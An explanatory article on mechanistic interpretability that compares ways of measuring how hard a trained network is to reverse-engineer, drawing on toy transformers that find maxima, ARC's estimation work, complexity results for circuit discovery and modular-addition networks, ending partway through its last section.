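# What Makes a Learned Algorithm Harder or Easier to Reverse-Engineer

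## What does it take to reverse-engineer a learned algorithm?

Reverse-engineering a neural network means working out, from the numbers inside it, the procedure that turns its inputs into its outputs, and stating it in a form a person can test. The field that attempts this is called mechanistic interpretability. Its researchers have explained some small networks almost completely, while others with only a few hundred adjustable numbers remain unexplained despite sustained effort. Size alone does not explain the difference. Most of the evidence on what else matters comes from toy models, small networks trained on a simple, fully specified task so that researchers can study them in detail.

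A network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that stay the same for every input, and its activations are the numbers it computes anew for each input. Training starts with random weights, runs the network on many examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, and repeatedly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. The developer decides what the network should achieve but doesn't design the procedure that training produces.

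Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compared a network's weights to the binary file of a compiled program and its activations to the computer's memory while that program runs. The comparison helps explain why researchers might study the weights instead of just testing the network. Testing every input is practical only when there are few of them. A network that takes four whole numbers between 0 and 63 has about 16.8 million possible inputs, which a computer can test, but one that takes ten has more than a billion billion. The weights are a finite description of what the network does on all of them. Olah also concluded that reverse-engineering a network should be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program.

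### A network that finds the largest of four numbers

Most current language models are transformers, and so are many toy models. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has 8,320 weights, and they get 99.92 percent of inputs right on average. They make a good running example because they have few parts.

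At each position in the input a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which in this network is a list of 32 numbers. It begins as a learned code for the number at that position plus a learned code for the position itself. Every later component reads from the stream and adds its result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer of a standard transformer as

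stream after = stream before + attention output + MLP output

and since each step is an addition, the final vector is a sum with one term for each component. An analyst can take that sum apart. A last matrix then turns the final vector into a score for every possible answer (a "logit"), and the highest score wins.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query from the stream at one position and a key from the stream at every position it can read, then multiplies the query with each key to get a score for each position. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and scales them to add up to one. Using the results as weights, the head averages the positions' values, which are also computed from the stream, and writes the average into the stream at the query's position. MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) process each position separately. They multiply the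 vector at that position by a matrix, apply a nonlinear function such as setting negative numbers to zero, and multiply by a second matrix. Transformers usually also normalize, or rescale, the stream before a component reads it.

The largest-of-four network has one layer with a single attention head, and no MLP layer or normalization. Gross and colleagues found that the head's attention score for a position rises by about 1.24 for each increase of 1 in the number at that position. After softmax, a number therefore gets roughly 3.4 times the weight of a number one smaller. Given 12, 50, 7 and 31, nearly all the weight falls on 50. The head then copies the number it attends to by raising that number's score as an answer.

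The margin is smaller for near ties. If the input is 50, 49, 49 and 49, the same arithmetic gives the 50 about 53 percent of the weight and the three 49s the rest.

### From behaviour to mechanism

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide reverse engineering into breaking the object into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions, starting again whenever validation fails. In practice, the analyst first defines the behaviour by specifying which inputs count, what the right answer is, and how to score the output. This takes one line for the largest-of-four network. For a language model it takes judgment, and the analyst may define a task that doesn't match any division within the network. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that an explanation can match a network well on average over a task but badly on individual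 inputs.

The next step is to locate the components, usually by looking for a circuit, the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out one behaviour. With a single head there is little to search through, so Gross and colleagues expanded the network's formula into three paths: one that determines where the head attends, one that determines what it copies, and one that bypasses the head. The bypass contributed almost nothing.

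Gross and colleagues formed the hypothesis about attention by looking at the weights. They multiplied out the matrices that set the attention scores and split the result into independent patterns. The strongest pattern was about 620 times as strong as the next. It depends on the size of the number that the head might attend to and hardly at all on the number at the attending position. The 64 by 64 table of scores therefore reduces almost to a single rising curve, a simplification that is possible in few networks.

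A hypothesis of this kind needs an experiment to test it. The crudest is ablation, which means removing a component, or replacing its output with a neutral value such as zero or its average, and seeing what changes. If the largest-of-four network works as described, the order of the numbers should not matter. When Gross and colleagues set the position-dependent part of the attention scores to zero, accuracy was essentially unchanged, going from 99.92 to 99.93 percent.

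In larger networks, an activation carries many pieces of information at once, and ablation destroys them all. Activation patching is more selective, since it copies a component's activity from one input's run into another's. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The analyst runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum sentence while overwriting one layer's output with the saved one, and checks how far the scores have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for each layer shows where the landmark matters. Both sentences are in English and about locations, so the comparison excludes components that handle only those facts.

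In the largest-of-four network, patching can force a specific mistake. Suppose the analyst records where the head attends on 12, 50, 7, 31 and imposes those attention weights on a run with 12, 20, 7, 31. If attention only chooses a position and copying only repeats the number there, the network should now answer 20 instead of the correct 31. Correctly predicting such a mistake is stronger evidence for a hypothesis than correctly predicting a right answer.

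The direction of the copying matters, and Heimersheim and Nanda think analysts underrate this. Copying activity from an altered input into a normal run tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, while copying from the normal run into an altered one tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Suppose component C needs signals from both A and B. Altering A alone breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone doesn't repair it, because B is still wrong. If C needs only one of the two signals, restoring A repairs the behaviour and altering A has no effect, so an analyst who only altered A would wrongly conclude that it plays no part.

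The remaining step is to check the explanation on inputs that weren't used to form it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results hold only for the kinds of prompt used to produce them, and Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field has often treated hypotheses as conclusions. Gross and colleagues had a strong test of their explanation, because they worked out the mechanism on one network and then confirmed it by measurement on all 151.

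Circuits in language models are hard to check because a common score, faithfulness, can be higher for the worse of two circuits. Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit's output matches the full network's when substitutes replace everything outside the circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits that automated methods had proposed for four language-model tasks. In 13 to 24 percent of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts. The rate of such reversals also depended heavily on the choice of substitute. On a task about completing a year with a later one, among circuits that the researchers had built by editing a published one, the rate was 4.4 percent when the substitutes came from other prompts and 53.4 percent when they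 were zeros. The test on new prompts also used substitutes from other prompts, which probably makes the 4.4 percent figure too low. Still, reversals appeared even when the score and the test used the same kind of substitute. A circuit with a high faithfulness score therefore still has to be tested on new inputs.

### Three grades of success

"We understand this network" can mean at least three things, and they differ enormously in price.

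The easiest grade of understanding to reach is knowing what function the network computes. For a toy model, the researcher mostly knows this already, having chosen the task. The match may not be exact, since a network that finds the maximum correctly 99.92 percent of the time still gets about 13,000 of the 16.8 million inputs wrong. For a language model, nobody has a specification to start from, so even this grade takes work.

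A more demanding grade is knowing which components compute the function and what each contributes. Most published work on circuits aims for this. Sharkey and colleagues list the usual criteria: the circuit should be faithful to the whole network, contain nothing superfluous and leave out nothing that matters. Circuits made of whole components are not unique, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out, so two analysts can find different circuits for the same behaviour that both meet these criteria.

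The most demanding grade of understanding is knowing why these particular weights produce the network's accuracy. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, uses this standard in *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks that it released in January 2026. For ARC, an explanation must yield a mechanistic estimate, which is a prediction of the network's average performance deduced from its weights and not from sample runs. A very poor estimate is easy to make. If a network must choose among ten answers, one can estimate its accuracy at 10 percent without examining its weights or running it. It is much harder to make an accurate estimate without using more computation than sampling would need.

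One network in the collection, with 432 parameters, finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers. ARC's researchers worked out what several of its neurons do, including one neuron that holds roughly the largest number seen up to the step before last. They also built a network by hand that works on the same principle and reaches 99 percent accuracy. The trained network is 95.3 percent accurate, but they could not derive that figure from its weights well enough to compete with running the network on random inputs. Most of the remaining neurons have dense connections, and the small errors in each approximate description add up.

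A network with 432 parameters counts as unexplained while one with 8,320 serves as a textbook case, partly because the two are judged by different standards. By ARC's standard, the larger network is not fully explained either. The description "Look hardest at the biggest number and repeat it" does not determine the output for 50, 49, 49, 49, which depends on small irregularities that the description leaves out. The best accuracy guarantee that Gross and colleagues derived from the mechanism without trying every input was about 95 percent.

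Researchers disagree about whether to demand the last grade. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as knowledge of mechanisms that lets one predict a network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal with it. An account of the components may well be enough for editing one behaviour. It is much less likely to be enough for ruling out a rare failure, since rare failures can depend on the details that an approximate account omits. Any claim that a property makes networks "hard to interpret" therefore needs to specify a grade, and many such claims do not.

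### Rules of thumb from toy models

In 2022 Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who had reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, published a long list of open problems for newcomers, with advice on how to pick a network they stood a chance of explaining. Nanda wrote that small networks are easier, and that having few layers matters more than having narrow ones. He also advised checking first that the next-smaller network cannot do the task as well. Ways to shrink a network include cutting layers, removing LayerNorm (a common form of normalization) and dropping the MLP layers so that only attention is left.

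Each piece of advice has a plausible reason. A model with fewer layers has less room for intermediate steps that mean nothing to a human reader. If a model has no MLP layers or normalization, an analyst can multiply out the matrices along each path, as Gross and colleagues did, and read the result in terms of inputs and answers. Nanda offered the advice as rules of thumb, and warned that some techniques that work well on toy models seem to work less well on larger ones.

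The successes since then do not test the advice very well. Researchers have tended to choose tasks because they looked tractable, a habit that Sharkey and colleagues call "streetlight interpretability", and the networks they explained often combined a single layer, no LayerNorm and an easy task. To find out which of these made the work easy, researchers need to compare networks that differ in one respect at a time.

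## How can the difficulty of an explanation be measured?

The difficulty of explaining a network can be measured by how hard it is to find an explanation, to state it, or to check it against the network. An explanation can be hard in one of these ways and easy in another. Finding the prime factors of a very large number can take years of computing time, but the factors fit on a few lines and a computer can check them instantly by multiplying them. Similarly, a team may need months to find a paragraph-long explanation of a network, while a program may quickly produce one that is too long for anyone to read.

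ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes three limits for a good explanation of a network. Up to constant factors, the explanation can be no longer than the network's list of weights, finding it can take no longer than training did, and using it to predict the network's average output can take no longer than estimating that average from random inputs. Most measures of difficulty cover only one or two of these quantities.

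### Hours and edges

Analyst hours directly measure the effort of finding an explanation, and a forecast of future work would ultimately have to be in hours or money. But hours depend on the analysts as much as on the network. Better tools reduce them, as does having explained a similar network before, which was the case with the 151 largest-of-four networks. Hours also give only a minimum when a network remains unexplained. ARC has spent far longer on networks that find the second-largest number than on any other family in its collection, and still hasn't explained the one with 432 parameters. An automated agent's success rate could be used instead, since different researchers can give the same agent the same networks.

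Circuit size is a measure of how hard an explanation is to state. An edge is a connection that carries one component's output to another, and the fewer edges a circuit has, the less there is to describe. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, treat the search for a circuit as an optimization problem over edges, because earlier automated methods relied on slow searches or inaccurate approximations.

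An edge count reflects where a computation happens but not what the computation is. When drawn in whole components, the circuit of the largest-of-four network has only two edges, one from the input to the head and one from the head to the output. But the head contains 4,096 weights, and the count would be the same whatever they computed. The count also depends on the analyst's choices. An edge between two components of this network carries a list of 32 numbers, while an edge between two neurons carries one, so counts at different levels of detail aren't comparable. Recovering 99 percent of a behaviour also usually takes more edges than recovering 90 percent.

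### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross and colleagues used proof length as a single measure of how hard an explanation is to state and check. They used their explanation of networks that find the largest of four numbers to prove theorems of the form "this network's accuracy over all possible inputs is at least b".

Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument, written by people, that a certain calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network with this architecture. The second is the record of a computer carrying out that calculation on one network's weights. The record is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by its number of arithmetic operations. They treated the computer's rounded arithmetic as exact and left that gap for later work. They devised 102 such calculations and ran them on all 151 networks. Training had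 used fewer than 2.5 percent of the possible inputs, so a guarantee over all inputs mostly concerns ones the network had never seen.

The longest proof requires no understanding of how the network works. A computer runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs and counts the right answers. This takes about 2^47 (140 trillion) operations and gives the exact accuracy, which is 0.9992 on average. Each additional number in the input multiplies the number of possible inputs by 64.

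A much shorter proof uses the fact that the network consists of three paths that add up. In the input 12, 50, 7, 31, the 50 has a special role because it is the maximum, and the 31 has one because the network reads its answer off at the last position. Softmax divides every position's contribution by the same positive total, which can't change which answer scores highest. Before that division, the lead of 50 over any wrong answer is a sum with one term for each position. Leaving aside the small effects of position, the lead on 12, 50, 7, 31 is therefore halfway between the leads on 12, 50, 12, 31 and 7, 50, 7, 31. If the network gets both of those inputs right, it must also get 12, 50, 7, 31 right.

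The computer therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different values: the maximum, the last number and one other. For each combination, it assumes the least favourable order. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the number of combinations grows with the cube of the number of possible values. It takes about 2^25 operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an accuracy of 0.953. This is lower than the true accuracy, partly because when the network fails on a simple input, the proof cannot count any mixture that depends on that input as correct, even if the network gets the mixture right.

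A proof that takes less than cubic time can't check every combination of three values, so the analysts had to use the rest of their explanation, that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. They chose a gap, grouped all numbers smaller than the maximum by at least that gap, and assumed that the head copies whichever member of the group would do the most harm. Inputs with a runner-up inside the gap count as errors, so if the gap is larger than 1, the input 50, 49, 49, 49 counts as an error. The best proof of this basic kind takes about 2^21 operations and guarantees an accuracy of 0.702.

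That figure depends on an algebraic step. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that both depend on the last number in the input. Minimizing each part separately is a quick way to find the lowest possible score, but the last number may then be 50 in one part and 12 in the other, which is impossible for a real input. If one part hardly varies with its other variable, the analyst can move its average over that variable into the other part and minimize again, which removes most of the inconsistency. Gross and colleagues knew from their reverse-engineering which parts hardly vary. Without this step, the guarantee is only 0.349, at about the same number of operations.

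| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 0.9992 | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 0.953 | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 0.702 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | 2^21 | 0.349 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, attention scores reduced to their main pattern | 2^22 | 0.675 | 2^12 |
| The same, without multiplying out the attention matrices | 2^21 | 0.316 | 2^12 |

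*Averages over 151 networks, from Gross and colleagues. Operations and dimensions are rounded to the nearest power of two.*

The length of a proof is meaningful only alongside what the proof guarantees, since proving that accuracy is at least zero takes no work. The length is also only that of the best proof found so far, and a shorter one may exist. Finally, the operations counted in the table don't include the work of devising 102 strategies.

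The last column of the table, unexplained dimensionality, is a more direct attempt to measure understanding. It is the number of free parameters that remain if the explanation's assumptions about structure are correct. To count them, Gross and colleagues split each proof into parts whose workings they used and parts they treated as black boxes, then counted the numbers needed to specify every black box. In the brute-force proof, the whole network is a black box. The network gives 64 scores for each of 64^4 inputs, so specifying it this way takes 2^30 numbers (about a billion), although it has only 8,320 weights.

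The measure also shows where understanding stopped. The table of what the head copies has 64 rows and 64 columns, or 2^12 entries, and no proof brings the measure much below that. Gross and colleagues knew that the head copies the number it attends to, but not how the weights do this, and they found no efficient way to bound the copying without multiplying out the matrices.

Unexplained dimensionality counts every free parameter the same, however much it matters, and takes the structural assumptions for granted. Two explanations can leave the same number of parameters free while one fits the network far better, as with the two sub-cubic proofs that guarantee 0.675 and 0.316. Gross and colleagues describe the relation between proof length and unexplained dimensionality as suggestive, which seems right. In the table, the proof that reduces attention to its main pattern leaves fewer dimensions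 unexplained than the basic sub-cubic proof but takes slightly more operations.

The advantage of an explanation over brute force grows with the number of inputs. Gross and colleagues applied the same strategies to networks that find the largest of 5, 10 and 20 numbers. For 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2^148 operations, 2^70 times as many as training GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed 88.4 percent accuracy. Its unexplained dimensionality stayed at about 2^14, while brute force's rose from 2^30 to 2^126.

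### Why shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees

Across different kinds of proof, those that use more understanding are shorter and guarantee less, but among proofs of the same kind, better understanding goes with a better guarantee. Gross and colleagues point out that this reversal, which depends on how the proofs are grouped, is an example of Simpson's paradox. Some of the 151 networks have attention scores that come closer than others' to a single rising curve, and proofs that rely on the curve guarantee more for those networks. The fit is loose, though. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, closeness to a single curve accounts for 41 percent of the variation in the guarantee.

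A short proof is a compressed description. For example, it might replace a table of 4,096 numbers with the statement that the attention score is a rising curve, though the numbers don't fit the curve exactly. The only safe way for a proof to handle the difference is to assume the worst. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that replaces the unexplained parts with whatever values would hurt accuracy most. The more an explanation leaves out, the more harm the proof may have to assume, even if that harm never occurs in the model.

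Errors multiply when several approximations follow one another. The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices: one for the number at the attending position, two belonging to the head, and one for the number the head might attend to. Gross and colleagues removed the strongest patterns from each matrix and asked how much the leftovers could change the scores. In the network they examined most closely, the effect was very small. When they multiplied out the leftovers, no two entries in the same row differed by more than 1.85. On this scale (before the network divides the scores by the square root of 32), a number's score rises by about 7 for each increase of 1, so this difference is at most about a quarter of the gap between the scores of consecutive numbers.

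A shorter proof has to avoid multiplying the matrices out, because that takes a lot of computation. Without the products, the analyst knows only the size of each leftover matrix. The four matrices can stretch a vector by factors of at most about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. If each one stretched most in exactly the direction that the previous one had stretched most, the entries could differ by about 43, or six steps. A measure of size that takes less computation, based on the sum of the squared entries, raises the limit to 2,732, or about 390 steps, in a network whose inputs span only 63.

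A more sophisticated method gave a limit of less than 8 while still multiplying some of the matrices. The version of this method that uses the least computation multiplies none of them and gave a limit of 97. In otherwise similar proofs for this network, switching to that version lowered the guaranteed accuracy from 0.635 to 0.293.

The leftover matrices look like noise, and noise from four sources mostly doesn't align. Gross and colleagues could observe this but had no short argument for why it happens. They suspect that often no such argument exists, and they call the problem compounding structureless error. A largest-of-four network has only one layer. The problem should be worse in a deep network, where each layer's approximation error adds to the error passed to the next.

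ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* makes the more general point that it is hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, mathematicians expect each digit to make up a tenth of the decimal expansion of pi, but nobody has proved it. ARC, which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, concluded that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal.

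### Estimates that can be wrong

ARC instead assumes there is no further structure until someone finds some. For pi, this gives the estimate that each digit appears one tenth of the time, which is unproven but very probably right. For a network, the analyst follows the computation from the weights, treats quantities as independent unless there is a known reason not to, and makes a best guess that later discoveries may overturn.

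Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, did this for a network that finds the largest of ten numbers. Wu represented each uncertain quantity inside the network by ten typical values and combined the quantities as if they were independent. The calculation took about three seconds and estimated that the network gives the right answer an average probability of 0.99992. The true figure is 0.99990. The cubic proof of Gross and colleagues guarantees an accuracy of at least 0.914 for networks with the same design. The results are not strictly comparable, because Wu used a different network, left out inputs with repeated numbers and measured probability instead of accuracy, but most of the gap comes from approximating the errors instead of bounding them.

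An accurate estimate for a nearly perfect network is only weak evidence that the method works, because "almost always right" would also have been a good guess. Wu therefore also tested the method on 100 copies of the network with random noise added to the weights. The estimates rose and fell with the true values but were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. An analyst can't detect such an error from the method alone, so estimates need to be graded separately, which ARC does in two ways.

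**Surprise accounting** grades an explanation in bits. An outcome with probability p carries log2(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. The total is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The explanation's own surprise counts how many times something in it "just worked out" with no reason given, or equivalently how many free choices it contains. The remaining surprise measures how unlikely the behaviour still seems to someone who accepts the explanation. These two quantities roughly correspond to the length of a proof and the looseness of its guarantee, but unlike length and looseness, they share a unit and can be added.

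ARC illustrates this with an eight-input circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. With no explanation, each combination could have come out either way, so the total is 256 bits. An analyst might notice that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. This observation adds 1 bit, since the gate could have been an AND, but it reduces the remaining surprise to 256 × log2(1/0.75), or about 106.25 bits, for a total of about 107.25.

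The analyst looks closer and sees that two halves of the circuit feed the last gate, and that the NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern. Recording this pattern takes 15 more bits and makes TRUE only slightly more likely, at 78 percent, so the total barely changes and is now 107.17 bits. The analyst then notices that wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR, which takes another 7 bits to record. Together, the two patterns show that one half is the exact negation of the other. Since "something or its negation" is always TRUE, no surprise remains, and the total falls to 23 bits.

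The solution depended on the middle step, even though that step scored very low on this measure when the analyst took it. A low score for a partial explanation may mean that the explanation is on the wrong track or that it needs only one more observation.

Surprise accounting also defines when a network is fully understood. ARC's criterion is that the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network. In the example, the total surprise was about equal to the number of random choices the circuit's designer had made, so there was nothing more to find. By the same test, a lookup table is a good enough explanation if a network has memorized unrelated facts and no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

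This accounting is hard to do in practice. The analyst has to decide what counts as a coincidence, and nobody knows exactly how many bits of optimization a training run applied, although the number of bits in the weights is an upper limit. Wu did not calculate the total for the largest-of-ten network but suspected that it would exceed the number of bits allowed. By this standard, ARC claims a more or less full understanding only of networks with up to 32 parameters. The total also does not measure how long the explanation took to find.

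**Squared error against compute** is the easier measure to apply. It compares a mechanistic estimate of the network's average output with random sampling, which runs the network on N random inputs and averages the results. The expected squared error of the sampled average is the variance of the output divided by N. For a network that is right 95.3 percent of the time, estimating its accuracy from 10,000 random inputs gives a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points. The mechanistic estimate does well if its squared error is smaller for the same amount of computation.

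A mechanistic estimate cannot rely on generalizing from examples. ARC describes an estimator whose explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0. The estimator then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A statistician would conclude that the average is close to 1, but a mechanistic estimator may correct only the 100 cases it has checked, because it has no basis in the weights for extending the result to other inputs.

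ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation that lets a mechanistic estimate do at least as well as sampling. It calls this the matching sampling principle. The first version had a loophole, because the "explanation" could simply be the correct average, written down in advance. ARC closed this by requiring good estimates for many randomly chosen questions about the same network. An estimate for one network can also be close by luck, so ARC averages the squared error over several training runs or over noisy copies of the weights.

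Sampling is hard to beat for estimating ordinary averages, but it works poorly for rare events. Suppose a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing it by sampling would take about 10^18 runs. Someone who knows from the network's structure that the conditions are independent can estimate each probability with about a million runs and multiply the three estimates.

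This measure has little to do with human understanding, as ARC acknowledges. An explanation may be as long and unreadable as the network itself, provided an algorithm can use it. A network can also score very well on this measure without having learned anything. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates for MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons and random, untrained weights. In some cases the estimates matched the squared error of sampling with less than a hundredth of the operations. These networks contain no algorithm to recover, and they are easy to estimate because their weights have no structure. The method doesn't yet extend to trained networks, where particular departures from randomness matter. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk about ARC's collection, Hilton (2026) recommended beating sampling as a practical intermediate target, but said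 this was surprisingly hard even for networks with dozens to hundreds of parameters.

### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Of the measures so far, only analyst hours include the effort of finding an explanation. Computer scientists can study that effort without analysts by asking how the number of steps a program needs must grow with the size of the problem. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked this about the search for circuits in MLPs, where a circuit is a subset of the neurons.

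One central problem is finding a sufficient circuit, one that gives the same output as the whole network when all other neurons are removed. A program is given a network, an input and a size limit, and must find a sufficient circuit within the limit or report that none exists. This problem is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no program can solve every case in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the network's size. Most of the other things that analysts look for are also computationally hard to find.

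| What the program must find or decide | For given inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A small circuit that is sufficient on its own | NP-complete | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| A few neurons whose ablation changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A few neurons whose patching produces a chosen output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A few neurons that overlap with every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
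| Whether the output survives the loss of any few neurons from a given set | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| A sufficient circuit with one neuron known to be indispensable to it | Tractable | Open |
| Neurons that respond to one group of inputs and not to another | Tractable | Open |

*Selected results from Adolfi and colleagues. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones, and coNP-complete problems are their yes-or-no mirror image.*

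Finding a circuit that works on all inputs, rather than only on given ones, is harder because even checking a proposed circuit becomes hard. A program can check one input by running the circuit and comparing the outputs, but to check all inputs it would have to rule out an exception anywhere. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a test set often fail elsewhere.

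They also found that the sufficient-circuit problem stays hard, under a standard assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, even if the depth, the numbers of inputs and outputs, the weights and the circuit are all small. This rules out methods whose running time grows steeply only with those quantities, such as the number of layers, and which would be manageable when they are small. There is also no efficient method that always comes within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit, or one that can come as close as the user likes given more time. Counting the sufficient circuits, which would show how likely a search is to find one by chance, is hard too.

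Determining whether a behaviour survives the loss of neurons becomes manageable if the set of neurons under suspicion is small. Finding a sufficient circuit is easy if the circuit needn't be small and only one of its neurons has to be indispensable. A program can remove neurons one at a time. The whole network reproduces the behaviour and an empty one doesn't, so some removal must break it. The circuit just before that removal is an answer, though it may contain any number of unnecessary neurons. Adolfi and colleagues note that a popular automated method, which removes components one by one as long as the behaviour hardly changes, is well suited to finding circuits of this kind. That would explain why its results are often useful but neither minimal nor reliable on new inputs.

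All of these hardness results concern the worst case. To prove them, Adolfi and colleagues translated problems already known to be hard into networks, so that finding the circuit would mean solving the original problem. This shows that circuits are hard to find in some networks, but not that training produces such networks. NP-complete problems are also often manageable in practice. Engineers routinely solve large cases of the best-known one, satisfiability, which asks whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating circuit searches for given inputs into satisfiability problems to use its solvers.

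They accept that trained networks might have some structure that makes circuits easier to find, but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because current methods often disagree with one another and return unfaithful circuits. This evidence is weak because a poor method can fail on an easy problem, and these methods are fast approximations that nobody designed to find the smallest circuit. The proofs also cover only MLPs, though transformers contain MLPs, and a search through their individual neurons faces the same difficulty.

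For toy models, the search may not be the obstacle. ARC's unexplained 432-parameter network has only 16 hidden neurons, so a computer can try all 65,536 subsets of them, but describing what the neurons compute is hard.

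## Which tasks produce readable algorithms?

Tasks with a known mathematical structure can lead to readable algorithms, but they don't always. A 512-neuron network that does modular addition has one of the best explanations in the field, while ARC's researchers could not describe 16 neurons well enough to account for their network's accuracy. Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as when 10 o'clock plus 5 hours gives 3 o'clock, and mathematicians understood it long before anyone trained a neural network on it. However, networks trained on the same structured task can learn different solutions, and analysts who know the mathematics well have still disagreed about what the networks do.

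### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and output the remainder after division by 113. The model has four attention heads, an MLP layer with 512 neurons and no LayerNorm. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually got nearly all the others right.

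The network places the numbers around a circle. At frequency k, each step of 1 turns the angle by w = 2πk/113, and the network's code for a number a contains cos(wa) and sin(wa). The attention and MLP layers then combine the two inputs according to the school identities for adding angles:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Wrapping around needs no extra step, because a full turn leads back to the start. To read off the answer, the last matrices give every candidate c the score

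cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

For example, 70 + 60 is 130, which leaves 17 modulo 113. At frequency 14, the number 70 sits at 242.1 degrees and 60 at 156.1 degrees. Their cosines are −0.468 and −0.914, and their sines are −0.884 and 0.405. The first identity gives 0.428 + 0.358 = 0.786, which is the cosine of 38.2 degrees, the angle of 17 on this circle.

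The network adds up scores from five frequencies because, on a single circle, a wrong answer can lie very close to the right one. At frequency 14, the number 25 is only 3.2 degrees from the correct answer, 17, and scores 0.998, but it scores poorly at two of the five frequencies.

| Frequency | Score of 17 (correct) | Score of 25 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
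| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

*Scores for 70 + 60, worked out from the formula with equal weight on each frequency. The trained network weights them somewhat unequally.*

The evidence for this account is strong. Only six of 56 possible frequencies are more than negligible in the codes for the numbers, and the later parts of the network use five of those six. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores explains 95 percent of the variance in the network's real scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores makes the network's loss (its measure of error) much worse. Keeping only those five reduces the loss by 70 percent, so the parts that the explanation leaves out were mostly noise.

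Nanda and colleagues also found that 433 of the 512 neurons closely follow a simple formula in one frequency, and that replacing those neurons with the formula didn't change the accuracy. They fitted these formulas to the neurons' activity, which doesn't show how the neurons multiply using ReLU, a function that only sets negative numbers to zero. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip and colleagues (2024) later described the neurons as together carrying out a numerical integration, and used this to bound the network's error.

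The task made the network much easier to analyze because it involves numbers that wrap around. The standard tool for such problems is the Fourier transform, which rewrites a table of numbers as a sum of waves. It reduced the network's tables of thousands of entries to a handful of large numbers. Without it, the same weights would have looked disordered.

### Two algorithms or one?

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, asked whether networks always find this algorithm, which they call the Clock. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59, varying the attention from a fixed, equal weight on every position to normal attention. They also varied the network's width and number of layers.

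With fixed attention, the network can only add the two numbers' codes together before the MLP layer, which amounts to taking the point halfway between them. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 5 lies on the line from the centre to 3. So does the midpoint of 2 and 4. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the direction of the line gives the answer. Zhong and colleagues call this procedure the Pizza, because each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices. It scores candidates by

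|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

which is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are. The Clock has to multiply its inputs, and attention can do that. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU neurons.

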